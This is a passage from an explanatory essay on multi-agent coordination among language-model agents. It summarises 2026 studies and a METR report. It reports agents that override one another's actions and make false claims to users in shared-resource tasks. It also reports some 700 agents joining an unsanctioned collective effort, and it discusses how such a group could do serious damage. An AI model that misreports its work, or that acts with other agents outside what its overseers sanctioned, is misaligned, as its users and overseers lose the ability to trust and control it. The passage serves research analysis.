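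*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested independent copies of one model in single-round games without communication. Each copy knew it was playing against itself. The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. In two-player games, the copies usually beat this benchmark and came close to the best joint result. They were most reliable when success meant choosing the same action. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell below the benchmark when success meant choosing different actions, as it does for the two help lines.

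Larger teams did worse. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below the Nash benchmark, and a model's size didn't predict its success. These results fit the arithmetic for two identical heads. Copies can easily choose the same action but have trouble choosing different ones, although a developer could fix many such cases by giving each copy a different number.

Agents can also be wrong about what they share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) used the game Cat and Dog, in which one agent can use a lamp to tell a partner which animal is behind a wall. The signal works only if both agents interpret it the same way. Removing the wall instead of signaling guarantees a score of 5. Different models playing together scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it always took a lit lamp to mean a cat, but another model might not.

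Among smaller models, more reasoning went with worse coordination, and the models more often convinced themselves of a shared convention that didn't exist. The heads of the help-line firm also acted on a false belief about each other. More thought doesn't help if it only makes an agent more confident in such a belief. However, the link between reasoning and worse coordination is a correlation in a few smaller models and may not hold for larger ones.

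*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested agents in a world where they had to gather resources, develop technology and build things together. Most models achieved about 6% of the possible total, whether the setting was easy, medium or hard, and performance didn't rise steadily with the number of parameters. In the construction tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 7%, every other language model scored 2% or less, and reference agents trained with reinforcement learning scored 0%. Scores this low are weak evidence about coordination specifically, because an agent that can't gather the materials never reaches the stage where it must build at the same time as its partners.

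These experiments make it hard to assume that coordination will improve automatically as models get larger. They are much weaker evidence about how well the most capable systems will coordinate, because stronger models than most of those tested already exist and developers can train models specifically to work in teams. In almost all of the failures, the models seem to share an aim but find a poor solution. If better training removes these failures, the forecast of a system that effectively pursues one objective will become more accurate.

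### Agents that serve different people

Conflicting aims enter when each agent has its own user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai (2026) tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios, and in each scenario they compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each agent served a single user. The agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue of code changes with a release deadline.

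The teams produced worse results for the group than the single coordinator did in all four settings. When they couldn't communicate, they collapsed completely in two of the settings. Even when they could communicate they did worse, and in the shared orders and bookings the single coordinator fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents stalled as teams grew, overrode each other's actions and made false claims.

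Conflict between the users can't explain the whole gap, because the single coordinator faced the same users and the same limited resources. The two arrangements differed in who decided and on whose behalf. The teams were suboptimal when judged by group results, but each agent's behaviour was not necessarily a mistake. An agent that wins a scarce appointment for its own user may be doing exactly what that user wants.

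Overriding could be a sign of cyclic choices. If one agent books a slot, another cancels the booking and the first books it again, the shared calendar goes through the same kind of cycle as the packaging firm. But two agents that both wanted the best schedule for everyone could override each other if they acted at the same time. Making them take turns would help distinguish the two explanations, as it did for the firms, provided the agents weren't misreading the calendar.

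A coordinator can resolve such conflicts by giving the group one consistent set of priorities, but this solution isn't neutral, because someone has to choose how much each user counts, just as the owner of the packaging firm has to weigh one brand against the other. Users who expect to lose may prefer a less effective arrangement in which their own agent can hold out for what they want.

### Large groups that act together

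Groups of agents may be able to act together even if they fail on benchmarks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one unsanctioned effort. This is evidence that many agents can work in the same direction without being told to, and that their joint effort can matter even if hundreds of others take no part.

A single episode is weak evidence that a group of AI agents had coherent preferences, because some utility function can nearly always be found to fit it. Agents with similar training and tasks may also pursue the same thing without the group weighing one outcome against another. To test the group's coherence, researchers would need to see what it chose across many situations. They would check whether it pursued the same result from a different starting point and whether it traded one thing for another at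 a consistent rate. A group could fail all of these tests and still do serious damage in a situation where most of its members happened to agree.
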